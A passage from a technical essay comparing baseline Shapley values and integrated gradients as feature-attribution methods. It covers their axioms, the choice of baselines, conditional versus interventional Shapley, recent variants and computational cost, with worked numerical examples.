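Some economists have therefore given up additivity. Wang and Zhu's method re-encodes every good, possibly on a nonlinear scale, so that all the slopes equal 1 along the diagonal, then divides the cost in proportion to the re-encoded demands. It satisfies both axioms. Koster's *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing* (1998) characterizes the Moulin-Shenker rule, which follows a path on which each agent's demand grows at a speed inversely proportional to its current marginal cost. This rule is ordinal and satisfies demand monotonicity.

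Neither method carries over easily to neural networks. Koster assumes that all marginal costs stay above some positive number, and Wang and Zhu's re-encoding fails if the cost does not depend on one of the goods. But a network's partial derivatives are often zero or negative. The path in both methods also depends on the function, so the attributions for an average of several models generally differ from the average of the models' attributions.

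### From cost-sharing theorems to models

In 2020, Sundararajan and Najmi extended Friedman and Moulin's results to models. They stated that baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, demand monotonicity and symmetry, and that IG is the only method that satisfies the same list with proportionality in place of demand monotonicity. Both statements also require completeness, which they treat as part of the attribution problem. Without completeness, a method that doubled every baseline Shapley attribution would also satisfy the first list of axioms.

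Their proof turns an attribution problem into cost-sharing problems by much the same steps that Lundstrom and colleagues later used to repair Friedman's theorem. It shifts and reflects the features, which affine scale invariance justifies, and adds a steep linear function, which linearity justifies.

However, Friedman and Moulin's theorem covers only methods that never give negative shares, and the listed axioms don't explicitly require this for models. Lundstrom and colleagues raised this objection in 2022, along with their objection to the 2017 claim about path methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn showed that adding non-decreasing positivity, which rules out negative attributions for non-decreasing functions, resolves this problem for IG. Adding it should also complete the argument for baseline Shapley, which satisfies the axiom too.

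### The symmetry theorem of 2017 and its correction

When they introduced IG, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had made a different claim, that IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. They considered two features that start at the same value and finish at the same value. If one falls behind the other somewhere along the path, one can build a function that treats the two alike and behaves like their product only on that stretch. The function's slope there is steeper with respect to the feature that is behind, so that feature gets more credit, which violates symmetry. The two features must therefore stay equal along the whole path.

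Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, made this argument rigorous and pointed out that it covers only pairs of features that share both a start value and an end value. For other pairs, the symmetry axiom doesn't constrain the path. They constructed a path that is straight only when the features match in this way, which shows that the straight line isn't the only path that satisfies the axiom. They called their path artificial and saw no reason to use it in place of the straight line.

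Their path can turn back on itself when the features' final values are far apart. From (0, 0) to (5, 1), for instance, the second feature first drops below zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simpler counterexample that is always monotone:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

For the product $x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 1), both exponents are 1, so the path is the diagonal and each feature gets 1/2. With explicand (1, 0.5), the path is $(t,\ 0.5\,t^{0.25})$. The second feature changes mostly near the start of this path, and the attributions are 0.4 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. IG gives each feature 0.25 for the same explicand.

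Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger form of symmetry, under which swapping two features' values and baselines must swap their attributions. This still isn't enough for uniqueness, because a method can satisfy it by using an edge path for one box, the mirror image of that path for the mirrored box, and the diagonal everywhere else.

Adding affine scale invariance solves the problem. If every feature changes between the baseline and the input, we can shift and rescale the features so that each goes from 0 to 1. Symmetry then keeps them equal along the whole path, so the path is the diagonal of the unit cube. Undoing the rescaling maps this diagonal to the straight line from the baseline to the input. IG is therefore the only method with a single monotone path that satisfies affine scale invariance and symmetry.

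The restriction to a single path is essential, since baseline Shapley satisfies both axioms too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan acknowledged that it satisfied their axioms but set it aside because it required too much computation. That is a good practical reason for using one path, but it doesn't make the attributions more accurate.

### Three characterizations without a restriction to one path

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove three theorems that single out IG among all methods that use a baseline, without assuming a path. Each theorem adapts or extends earlier ideas, and the axioms are:

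- Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.
- Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. For networks with kinks, one must either add non-decreasing positivity or restate symmetric monotonicity in terms of small finite changes.
- Linearity, division of products of powers by exponent, and continuity of Taylor approximations. This theorem covers only analytic functions, those that equal their Taylor series near every point.

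The list with proportionality is the repaired version of Sundararajan and Najmi's result. It doesn't include dummy, which follows from the other axioms.

Symmetric monotonicity, which goes back to the economist H. Peyton Young, requires that if a model $F$'s slope in feature $i$ is at most a model $G$'s slope in feature $j$ everywhere, then feature $i$'s attribution for $F$, per unit of change in the feature, is at most feature $j$'s for $G$. If the two slopes are equal everywhere, the comparison holds in both directions, so the attributions per unit must be equal. Features that don't change must get zero attribution.

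This lets us find attributions without integrating along a path. The slope of $x_1^2x_2$ in $x_2$ is $x_1^2$, which is also the slope of $x_1^3/3$ in $x_1$. At the explicand (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, $x_1$ gets the whole 1/3 in $x_1^3/3$ because it is the only feature. The attribution to $x_2$ in $x_1^2x_2$ must therefore also be 1/3, and by completeness $x_1$ gets the remaining 2/3.

Baseline Shapley fails this axiom on the cube of a sum. The slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal everywhere, but baseline Shapley attributes 34 per unit to $x_1$ and 46 per unit to $x_2$. IG attributes 36 per unit to both. Baseline Shapley does satisfy the axiom if we only compare the same feature across two models, because each of the feature's marginal contributions is an integral of its slope along an edge.

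The theorem about products of powers assumes something close to its conclusion, because it divides a product's value among the features in proportion to their exponents, as IG does. Continuity of Taylor approximations then extends this rule to other functions by requiring that the attributions for a function's Taylor polynomials approach those for the function itself. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the rule as fair because the exponent counts how often each feature enters the multiplication, but someone who considers all the factors equally necessary has no reason to accept it.

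### Symmetry is not redundant

Lundberg and Lee also made a uniqueness claim in their 2017 paper on SHAP. They relied on Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value and argued that its symmetry axiom was redundant. Three properties would then be enough: local accuracy, which is completeness; missingness, which gives absent features zero attribution; and consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if its marginal contributions don't fall.

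Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with a method that adds the features in one fixed order and gives each its marginal contribution. This method has all three properties. For $x_1x_2x_3$, with every feature going from 0 to 1, it attributes 1 to the last feature and 0 to the others, whereas the Shapley value attributes 1/3 to each. Averaging the marginal contributions over any other distribution of orders also satisfies the three properties, so symmetry is what singles out the equal weighting of all orders.

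They also criticize Deep SHAP, a faster variant that applies the Shapley value layer by layer. If a network computes $x_1x_2$ first and then multiplies the result by $x_3$, Deep SHAP gives half the credit to $x_3$ and a quarter to each of the others. If the network computes $x_2x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets half the credit instead. The two networks compute the same function, so Deep SHAP violates implementation invariance, and both sets of attributions violate symmetry. Baseline Shapley and IG, when applied to the whole network, depend only on the function it computes, so they satisfy implementation invariance.

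### Changes of coordinates inside a network

When the features are activations in a hidden layer, the axiom of consistency under changes of coordinates favors IG. Income and debt have meanings of their own, but a hidden layer's activations can often be rewritten in other coordinates without changing what the network computes. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) looks for coordinates that make the interactions between features in neighboring layers sparse. It uses IG to measure the strength of these interactions because, according to the paper, IG is the only method that combines consistency under changes of coordinates with implementation invariance, completeness, sensitivity and linearity.

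The function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ illustrates the difference. We can replace $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $s = x_1 + x_2$ and $r = x_1 - 5x_2$, which makes the function $s^3$. At the explicand (5, 1), $s = 6$ and $r = 0$, so only $s$ has changed from its baseline of zero. Both methods therefore attribute all 216 to $s$, or 36 per unit. One unit of either original feature adds one unit to $s$, so consistency requires 36 per unit for each original feature. In the original coordinates, IG attributes 36 per unit to both features, while baseline Shapley attributes 34 per unit to $x_1$ and 46 per unit to $x_2$.

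One can always choose coordinates in which a single axis points from the baseline to the explicand. The other coordinates then don't change, so the only monotone path is the straight line. Baseline Shapley depends on the box, and rotating the axes gives a box with different corners.

The argument is weaker for layers with ReLU activations, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a natural set of coordinates. The argument also doesn't apply to most input features, because people rarely need to know how much a combination such as income minus five times debt contributed to a loan decision.

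### The axioms side by side

The table lists the axioms for baseline Shapley and IG, with an example of each failure. All the examples have a baseline of zeros.

| Axiom | Baseline Shapley | IG | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry | Yes | Yes | |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | |
| Non-decreasing positivity | Yes | Yes | |
| Affine scale invariance | Yes | Yes | |
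| Demand monotonicity | Yes | No | $\min(x_1, 1)$: raising $x_1$ from 0.5 to 2 cuts its IG from 0.5 to 0 |
| Ordinality | Yes | No | $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1): storing $x_1^2$ changes IG from 2/3, 1/3 to 1/2, 1/2 |
| Proportionality | No | Yes | $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1): 170 and 46 are not in the ratio 5 to 1 |
| Symmetric monotonicity | No | Yes | Same function: equal slopes, but 34 and 46 per unit |
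| Consistency under linear changes of coordinates | No | Yes | Same function: 36 per unit after the change to $s$ and $r$ |
| Upper bound | No | No | Same function: $x_2$ gets 46 or 36, above the bound of 8 |

In the first example of failure, 1 stands for the fixed value of the second feature.

### Do the axioms suit models?

When agents split a bill, demand monotonicity prevents an agent from paying less by ordering more. Input features don't choose their values, so this reason doesn't carry over to attribution, but the axiom still matters when people compare explanations. Suppose a lender's score is the minimum of an income rating and a collateral rating. Two applicants have a collateral rating of 1, and their income ratings are 0.5 and 2. IG attributes 0.5 to the first applicant's income and 0 to the second's. Someone comparing the two explanations might conclude that higher income lowers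 the score. Sundararajan and Najmi warn of this misreading when they discuss conditional Shapley, which can also violate the axiom. The axiom matters little for a single explanation, and it doesn't cover features that sometimes raise and sometimes lower the model's output.

Together with affine scale invariance, proportionality covers any function of a weighted sum, such as logistic regression, with any baseline. Alone, it applies to very few models, because few simply add up their inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn motivate the axiom with investors who put money into a common fund and share the return, and they admit that it looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

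Suppose a logistic regression starts from log-odds of −2 at the baseline, and two features add 3 and 1, raising the log-odds to 2. The predicted probability rises from 0.119 to 0.881. IG divides this increase into 0.571 and 0.190, which preserves the ratio of 3 to 1. Baseline Shapley divides it into 0.612 and 0.150, a ratio of about 4 to 1. For the log-odds, both methods give 3 and 1. IG therefore gives the features the same relative importance whether it is applied to the log-odds or the probability. This is an advantage for such models, but the argument doesn't extend to models in which features interact before the last step.

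How much ordinality matters depends on how the features are encoded. Subtracting a feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation is an affine change, so this common preparation step affects neither method's attributions as long as the baseline is transformed too. Taking a logarithm is not affine. If one model uses income and an equivalent model uses its logarithm, IG can give the same applicant different attributions under the two models, while baseline Shapley gives the same ones. Images raise the same problem because stored pixel values are not proportional to the amount of light. IG's straight path from black to the image in stored values is a curve in light intensity, and neither scale is clearly the right one for an explanation.

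Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists. They believe the axioms that distinguish IG indicate the contexts in which it is preferable, and that other methods may be preferable in other contexts because of their own properties.

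## Baselines and the meaning of an absent feature

The axioms hold for any baseline, so they don't determine which one to use. Yet changing the baseline can change the attributions more than switching between the two methods does, as it did for the product $x_1x_2$.

Baseline Shapley uses the baseline's values for absent features, so it runs the model on mixtures of the baseline and the explicand. IG uses the baseline as the starting point of its path. If the baseline is a black image, IG runs the model on darker versions of the whole image, whereas baseline Shapley blacks out some pixels and leaves the others at full brightness. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the partly blacked-out inputs less realistic. The two uses of the baseline are still closely related, because the starting point of a path also represents an input without the features. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution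 Baselines* (2020) therefore connects the choice of baseline in path methods to the question of what it means for a feature to be missing.

### A shared blind spot

If a feature has the same value in the explicand and the baseline, both methods give it zero attribution. In IG, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. In baseline Shapley, switching the feature on does not change the model's output, so all its marginal contributions are zero.

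Suppose a classifier recognizes a penguin partly by its black back. With a black baseline, IG gives the black pixels zero attribution, however much the classifier depends on them. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) raises this objection to the usual all-zero baseline for images. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels. With a black baseline, nearly black pixels can also receive too little attribution, because IG multiplies their average gradient by their small difference from the baseline. *Local path integration for attribution* shows an example in which IG underestimates the importance of an image's darker pixels.

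The blind spot can also be useful. Someone refused a loan may want to know only about things they can change. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on features that can't be changed, such as age. Those features then get zero attribution, and the explanation covers only changeable features, such as education.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommended a baseline with an output near zero, but many inputs can meet this condition. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, give the example $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6$, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. All three baselines give the same attribution here, because completeness assigns the whole change in output to the only feature. With two features, the choice of baseline can change the attributions. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ is zero at (0, 0), (1, 0) and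 (0, 1). For the explicand (1, 1), the first baseline splits the output equally, the second gives it all to $x_2$ and the third gives it all to $x_1$.

### Averaging over baselines

Instead of choosing one baseline, we can draw many from a distribution $D$, usually the training data, and average the results. For baseline Shapley this gives random-baseline Shapley, whose value function is

$$v(S) = E_{x' \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})\bigr]$$

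Other papers call it interventional or marginal Shapley. Because the Shapley value is linear in $v$, averaging the model's outputs over the baselines and then computing attributions gives the same result as computing attributions for each baseline and averaging those.

On the gradient side, Erion and colleagues defined expected gradients as the average of IG over baselines:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = E_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

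Here a random position $\alpha$ on the line replaces the integral, which makes the method easy to estimate by sampling.

With a single baseline $x'$, attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Random-baseline Shapley and expected gradients both average them over baselines, so their attributions add up to $f(x) - E[f(x')]$, the difference between the output and the average output over the baselines.

The attributions depend on whether each baseline is a complete row of data or combines values from different rows. Sundararajan and Najmi take $f = x_1x_2$ with the explicand (1, 1) and data in which (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally likely. With complete rows, the average output over the baselines is 0.5 and each feature gets 0.25. If we draw the two values independently, that average falls to 0.25 and each feature gets 0.375.

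If baseline Shapley and IG agree for every baseline, their averages over baselines agree too. If they disagree for some baselines, the averages can still agree because the differences can cancel. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), IG's attribution to $x_1$ is 10 higher than baseline Shapley's when the baseline is (0, 0). It is 10 lower (−1,260 instead of −1,250) when the baseline is (10, 2), on the opposite side of the explicand. Averaged over the two baselines, both methods attribute −540 to $x_1$ and −108 to $x_2$.

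The gap cancels for any cubic function if the baselines are symmetric around the explicand, because the gap changes sign when all the distances do. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes a normal distribution centered on the explicand as a common choice for such baselines. The serious drawback is that the attributions in a linear model also cancel, so every feature gets zero.

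Averaging over baselines doesn't fully remove the blind spot either. For a linear model with coefficients $b_i$, random-baseline Shapley and expected gradients both give $b_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average. Black pixels can now get credit, but a pixel at its average brightness still gets none. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think this is right because a feature at its average doesn't help explain why the output differs from its average.

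They defend a related departure from symmetry in the same way. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. Feature $x_1$ is 2 in 90% of cases, and $x_2$ is 2 in 50%. At (2, 2) the attributions are 0.1 and 0.5, although $f$ is symmetric in the two features. A value of 2 is less common for $x_2$ than for $x_1$, so $x_2$ accounts for more of the difference from the average of $f$.

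### Conditional expectations

Random baselines fill in absent features without regard to the features that are present. Conditional Shapley uses the expected output given the present features:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The attributions from conditional-expectation Shapley add up to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$, the same total as for random-baseline Shapley with the same data. The two methods give the same attributions when the features are independent, but they can differ a great deal when features are correlated.

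Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with the model $f = x_1$ and a second feature, $x_2$, that always equals $x_1$. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the explicand is (1, 1).

| Features present | $v$ with random baselines | $v$ with conditional expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The value functions differ only in the third row. If we know that $x_2$ is 1, then $x_1$ must be 1 too, and so must the output. With random baselines, adding $x_2$ never changes $v$, so the attributions are 0.5 and 0. With conditional expectations, whichever feature is added first raises $v$ from 0.5 to 1, so each feature gets 0.25.

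Expected gradients also gives 0.5 and 0. Half of the baselines are (0, 0), for which IG gives 1 and 0, and half are (1, 1), for which it gives 0 and 0.

The credit for $x_2$ is consistent with the dummy axiom, which every Shapley value satisfies, because the Shapley axioms apply to $v$, not to $f$. The conditional value function depends on $x_2$ even though the model doesn't.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 patients with ten features, using a procedure that sets weak coefficients to zero. The fitted model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional Shapley still gave credit to the seven unused features, while baseline Shapley gave them zero.

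Some of this credit may come from sparse data. If no other patient shares the explicand's exact value on any feature, any one feature identifies the patient. In every ordering, the first feature then gets the whole difference from the average, so over all orderings the features get equal shares. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data makes all ten attributions identical. Counting patients with similar values as matches reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values have to be. Better estimates wouldn't remove the effect altogether, because it also occurs in the copying example, where we know the distribution exactly.

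Conditional Shapley values can also mislead people who compare explanations. In another of their examples, $f = 100x_1 + x_2$ and the data points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 while $x_1$ is 1 raises the output but lowers the attribution to $x_2$ from about 16.1 to −7.9. When $x_2$ is 0, $x_1$ must be 1, so the attribution to $x_2$ includes some of the large effect of $x_1$.

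They also say that conditional Shapley violates linearity, but their example doesn't establish this. They explain two models using one feature each, then the sum of the models using both features. If we use the same two features for all three models, the attributions for the first two do sum to those for the third, because conditional expectations are linear. The example does show that adding an unused feature to the list can change the attributions of the others.

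### Intervening or conditioning

The conditional expectations in SHAP are hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximated them with unconditional ones, which amounts to random-baseline Shapley. Janzing and colleagues argue that the unconditional expectations are the right definition, and that work on better estimates of the conditional ones is a step backward.

They distinguish a feature of the world from the number that someone enters into a program. Age and income may be correlated among applicants, but the program accepts any combination of the two. Its inputs cause its output, so we can ask what happens when we set some inputs and leave the others to vary as they usually do. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks an intervention,

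$$E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = E\bigl[f(x_S;\, X_{N \setminus S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the value function of random-baseline Shapley. This argument doesn't require any knowledge of how age affects income in the world.

Their experiments add little to this argument. They used linear models and took $b_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ as the correct attribution, and found that unconditional expectations came closer to it. But unconditional expectations give exactly that formula for a linear model.

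The main argument against intervening is that it produces inputs that can't occur. In the copying example, random-baseline Shapley runs the model on (1, 0), although the two features are always equal. Suppose the model is $f = x_1 + 10x_1(1 - x_2)$. On real data it gives the same output as $x_1$, because the second term is zero whenever the features are equal. But at (1, 0) it gives 11, and random-baseline Shapley and expected gradients now attribute 3 to $x_1$ and −2.5 to $x_2$. The output at (1, 0) determines these attributions, but the training data don't constrain it.

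Conditional Shapley gives 0.25 and 0.25 for both models, because it uses only outputs on inputs that can occur. Its attributions are therefore the same whether a model uses $x_1$, $x_2$ or their average.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right method depends on the purpose of the explanation. Intervening is true to the model, while conditioning is true to the data. Take $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, one of their examples, with normally distributed features that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At (1, 1, 1), intervening always gives 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of $\rho$ and $x_1$ is independent of both, conditioning gives

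$$\phi_1 = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + \frac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \frac{\rho}{2}$$

As the correlation approaches 1, the second and third attributions both approach 2.5.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the first purpose with loans. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their attributions, and set the top features to their averages, one after another. This reduced the predicted risk much more when the rankings came from intervening than when they came from conditioning. The test favors intervening, because for this kind of model intervening ranks features by how much setting them to their averages changes the log-odds. But the test is also close to what a rejected applicant wants to know.

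For the second purpose, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditioning recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gives credit to genes the model dropped. Intervening did better when the model was fitted with a procedure that spreads coefficients over correlated genes. Either the fitting procedure or the explanation can therefore spread credit over correlated genes.

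Conditioning might also help to detect bias. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and conditional Shapley values still gave the index credit because it correlates with features in the model. The same could happen with a protected characteristic that a lender had deliberately left out. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that checking the correlations directly would also reveal such a link. Because conditional Shapley values can credit features that the model doesn't use, an auditor who wants to know which inputs the model uses needs the interventional version.

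### Why no path gives conditional Shapley

Random-baseline Shapley is still an average over edge paths, but conditional Shapley can't be an average of path integrals of $f$. In the copying example, conditional Shapley gives $x_2$ an attribution of 0.25. The slope of $f = x_1$ in $x_2$ is zero everywhere, so every path integral of $f$ gives $x_2$ zero, whatever the path or baseline, and so does every average of such integrals.

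Conditional Shapley is still IG on the multilinear interpolation of its own value function, which here is

$$g(t_1, t_2) = 0.5 + 0.5t_1 + 0.5t_2 - 0.5t_1t_2$$

Its slope in $t_2$ is $0.5 - 0.5t_1$, which averages 0.25 along the diagonal. The dependence on the second feature comes from the data, through the conditional expectations.

### Paths through distributions

In June 2026, *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* introduced Reveal-IG, which also integrates an expected output instead of $f$ itself. Its path runs through probability distributions. It starts with a broad distribution over inputs, which represents knowing little about the explicand, and ends with a narrow one around the explicand. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the distribution, the method integrates the gradient of

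$$G(\theta) = E_{z \sim q_\theta}[f(z)]$$

For images, each color value has its own normal distribution. The mean moves from 0, the average after normalization, to the explicand's value, and the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to, for example, 0.25. A feature's attribution is the sum of the contributions from these two changes.

Suppose $f = x^2$ and the explicand is 2. The expected output is the squared mean plus the variance, and it rises from 1 to 4.0625. The change in the mean contributes 4 and the change in the variance contributes −0.9375. These attributions add up to 3.0625, the change in the expected output. The final expected output is slightly above $f(2) = 4$ because the last distribution still has a variance of 0.0625.

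The method can also give a nonzero attribution to a feature whose value equals the starting mean. For $x^2$ at 0, the mean doesn't move but the variance falls, and the attribution is −0.9375. In a linear model the variance has no effect, so such a feature gets zero.

SHAP and Reveal-IG differ in how many steps each feature takes from unknown to known. With a single step per feature, averaging over the feature orders gives SHAP. With more steps, the result gets closer to Reveal-IG, much as baseline Shapley approaches IG when its steps get smaller.

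But Reveal-IG doesn't reproduce conditional Shapley. The distributions tested so far treat features as independent. In the copying example, the expected output depends only on the distribution of $x_1$, and if that distribution narrows to the single value 1, the attributions are again 0.5 and 0.

### Passing credit to causes

*Causal Integrated Gradients*, from October 2026, brings dependence between features into IG by a different route. It requires a graph that shows which features cause which others, such as genes that regulate other genes. The inputs still move along IG's straight line, but the method divides each feature's movement into a part that its causes explain and a part that they don't:

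$$\frac{d\gamma_j}{d\alpha} = \frac{\partial \gamma_j}{\partial \alpha} + \sum_{i \to j} \frac{\partial \gamma_j}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}$$

The sum runs over the direct causes $i$ of feature $j$. The credit for the first term stays with feature $j$, and the credit for each of the other terms goes to the corresponding cause. The slopes $\partial\gamma_j/\partial\gamma_i$ come from a separate model trained to predict each feature from its causes.

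Suppose the model is $f = x_2$, both features go from 0 to 1, and each unit of $x_1$ adds 0.6 to $x_2$. IG gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, while Causal Integrated Gradients gives 0.6 to $x_1$ and 0.4 to $x_2$. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ instead, $x_1$ gets no credit for the change in $x_2$, and the causal attributions are also 0 and 1. Conditional Shapley does not distinguish between these causal directions because it uses correlations, which have no direction.

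The attributions still add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, because the method only moves credit from one feature to another. It violates the dummy axiom by design, so that a gene can get credit for its effects on other genes even if the model doesn't use it. A version that averages over baselines extends expected gradients in the same way.

The results depend on the graph. In tests, extra arrows did little harm, but missing or reversed ones made the attributions worse. The method also wrongly credits a feature with the influence of an unmeasured common cause. Like conditional Shapley, the method is true to the data, and the paper advises against using it to debug a model.

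### Baselines between the two inputs

Other researchers choose baselines that lie between the original baseline and the explicand. Liu and colleagues propose Shapley Integrated Gradients, which uses coalitions as baselines. Each baseline gives a random set of features their explicand values and leaves the rest at their original baseline values. The method computes IG from each baseline to the explicand and averages the results over many such sets.

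Suppose we apply IG to $f(x) = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), with half of the baselines at (0, 0), a quarter at (5, 0) and a quarter at (0, 1). The attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 180 and 36 from (0, 0), 0 and 91 from (5, 0), and 215 and 0 from (0, 1). Their weighted averages are 143.75 and 40.75, which add up to 184.5 rather than 216 because the total is $f(x)$ minus the average output at the baselines. IG, like baseline Shapley, gives zero to a feature whose baseline value equals its input value, and these zeros lower the averages.

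Liu and colleagues aim only for the right proportions. Here their method gives $x_1$ 77.9% of the total, compared with 78.7% under baseline Shapley and 83.3% under IG. They acknowledge that error comes from sampling a limited number of sets and from using IG in place of true marginal contributions.

With more than two features, their algorithm also samples set sizes incorrectly. The Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight, as their proof assumes, but the algorithm chooses each size in proportion to the weight of a single set of that size, which is much larger for very small and very large sets. With ten features, about 86% of its baselines have either no features switched on or all but one, instead of 20%. In small maze problems with 12 or 20 players, its ranking of the players was still closer to the Shapley ranking than IG's was with zero, average or random baselines.

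Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, take baselines from the straight line itself. IG from a point a fraction $s$ of the way along covers only the rest of the line, from $s$ to 1. If $G(\alpha)$ is the probability that $s$ is at most $\alpha$, averaging over $s$ gives

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

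This is IG with less weight on the slopes near the original baseline, so it needs no random sampling. If all points are equally likely, $G(\alpha) = \alpha$. For the cube of a sum, the attributions are then 135 and 27. They add up to 162, which is 216 minus 54, the average output along the line. A feature that equals its original baseline value still gets zero, because it has the same value in every sampled baseline.

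Kamalov and colleagues prove that random noise in the gradients causes a third as much variance under uniform sampling as under IG. Part of this reduction comes from shrinking the attributions. In a linear model, all attributions fall by half, and doubling them to restore their size multiplies the variance by four, which leaves it a third higher than under IG. The method does better when the slopes are steepest near the explicand. For the cube of a sum, the attributions fall by only a quarter, and after the same correction the variance is about 59% of its value under IG.

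## Computing cost, and models without usable gradients

The computation needed for Shapley values depends mainly on the number of features, while for IG it depends on how much the model's gradients change along the straight line. With thousands of features, IG usually takes far less computation. But it requires gradients, and some common models, such as decision trees, have gradients that are zero almost everywhere.

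### Evaluations and orderings

Computing Shapley values exactly requires $v(S)$ for all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ features. For 20 features, that is 1,048,576 model evaluations, which take about 17 minutes at a thousand per second. At the same rate, 30 features take more than 12 days. Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible above 20 features. If $v(S)$ is itself an average over 100 baselines, the number of model evaluations is 100 times higher.

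Štrumbelj and Kononenko already avoided this problem by sampling. One draws a random ordering of the features, switches them from baseline to explicand one at a time in that order, and records each change in the output. This takes about $n$ evaluations and gives every feature one marginal contribution. Averaging each feature's contributions over $M$ orderings gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, with a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$.

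For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), one ordering attributes 125 to $x_1$ and the other 215, so an estimate from a single random ordering differs from the Shapley value of 170 by 45. The typical error falls to 4.5 with 100 random orderings and to 0.45 with 10,000. Completeness holds on every ordering, so the attributions always add up to 216 and checking the total can't reveal sampling error. One can see that error in the spread of the marginal contributions instead.

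IG needs one gradient at each sampled point on the line. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, finds all $n$ partial derivatives in one backward pass. This usually takes at most a few times as long as computing the output.

| Features | Exact Shapley: evaluations | 100 sampled orderings: evaluations | IG with 50 points: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1,000 | 50 |
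| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 2,000 | 50 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | about 10,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | about $10^{3010}$ | about 1,000,000 | 50 |

The last row is for a 100-by-100-pixel image, the example Sundararajan and colleagues used in 2017. A single ordering of its pixels takes 10,000 evaluations, whereas they found that 20 to 300 gradients were usually enough for IG. To compute Shapley values for images, people often group the pixels into a few dozen regions and treat each region as a feature. This makes the computation feasible but changes the attributions, because Shapley values depend on what counts as one feature.

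### More accurate sampling

One way to improve sampling is to follow each random ordering of the features with its reverse. For two features, a single pair gives the exact Shapley values. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) tested sampling with and without this pairing, using 32 to 1,024 orderings on four simulated tasks. The estimated rankings approached the exact ones as the number of orderings grew, and sampling took negligible time compared with the exact computation.

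KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, samples sets of features instead of orderings. It looks for attributions $\phi_i$ such that $v(\varnothing)$ plus the attributions of the features in $S$ comes as close as possible to $v(S)$. The fit is a weighted regression in which each set has the weight

$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match the model exactly on those two sets, which enforces completeness. If the regression includes every set, its solution is the Shapley value. For the cube of a sum, the two single-feature sets have equal weights and outputs of 125 and 1. The fit minimizes $(\phi_1 - 125)^2 + (\phi_2 - 1)^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 216$. At the minimum, each attribution is 45 above its target, which gives 170 and 46.

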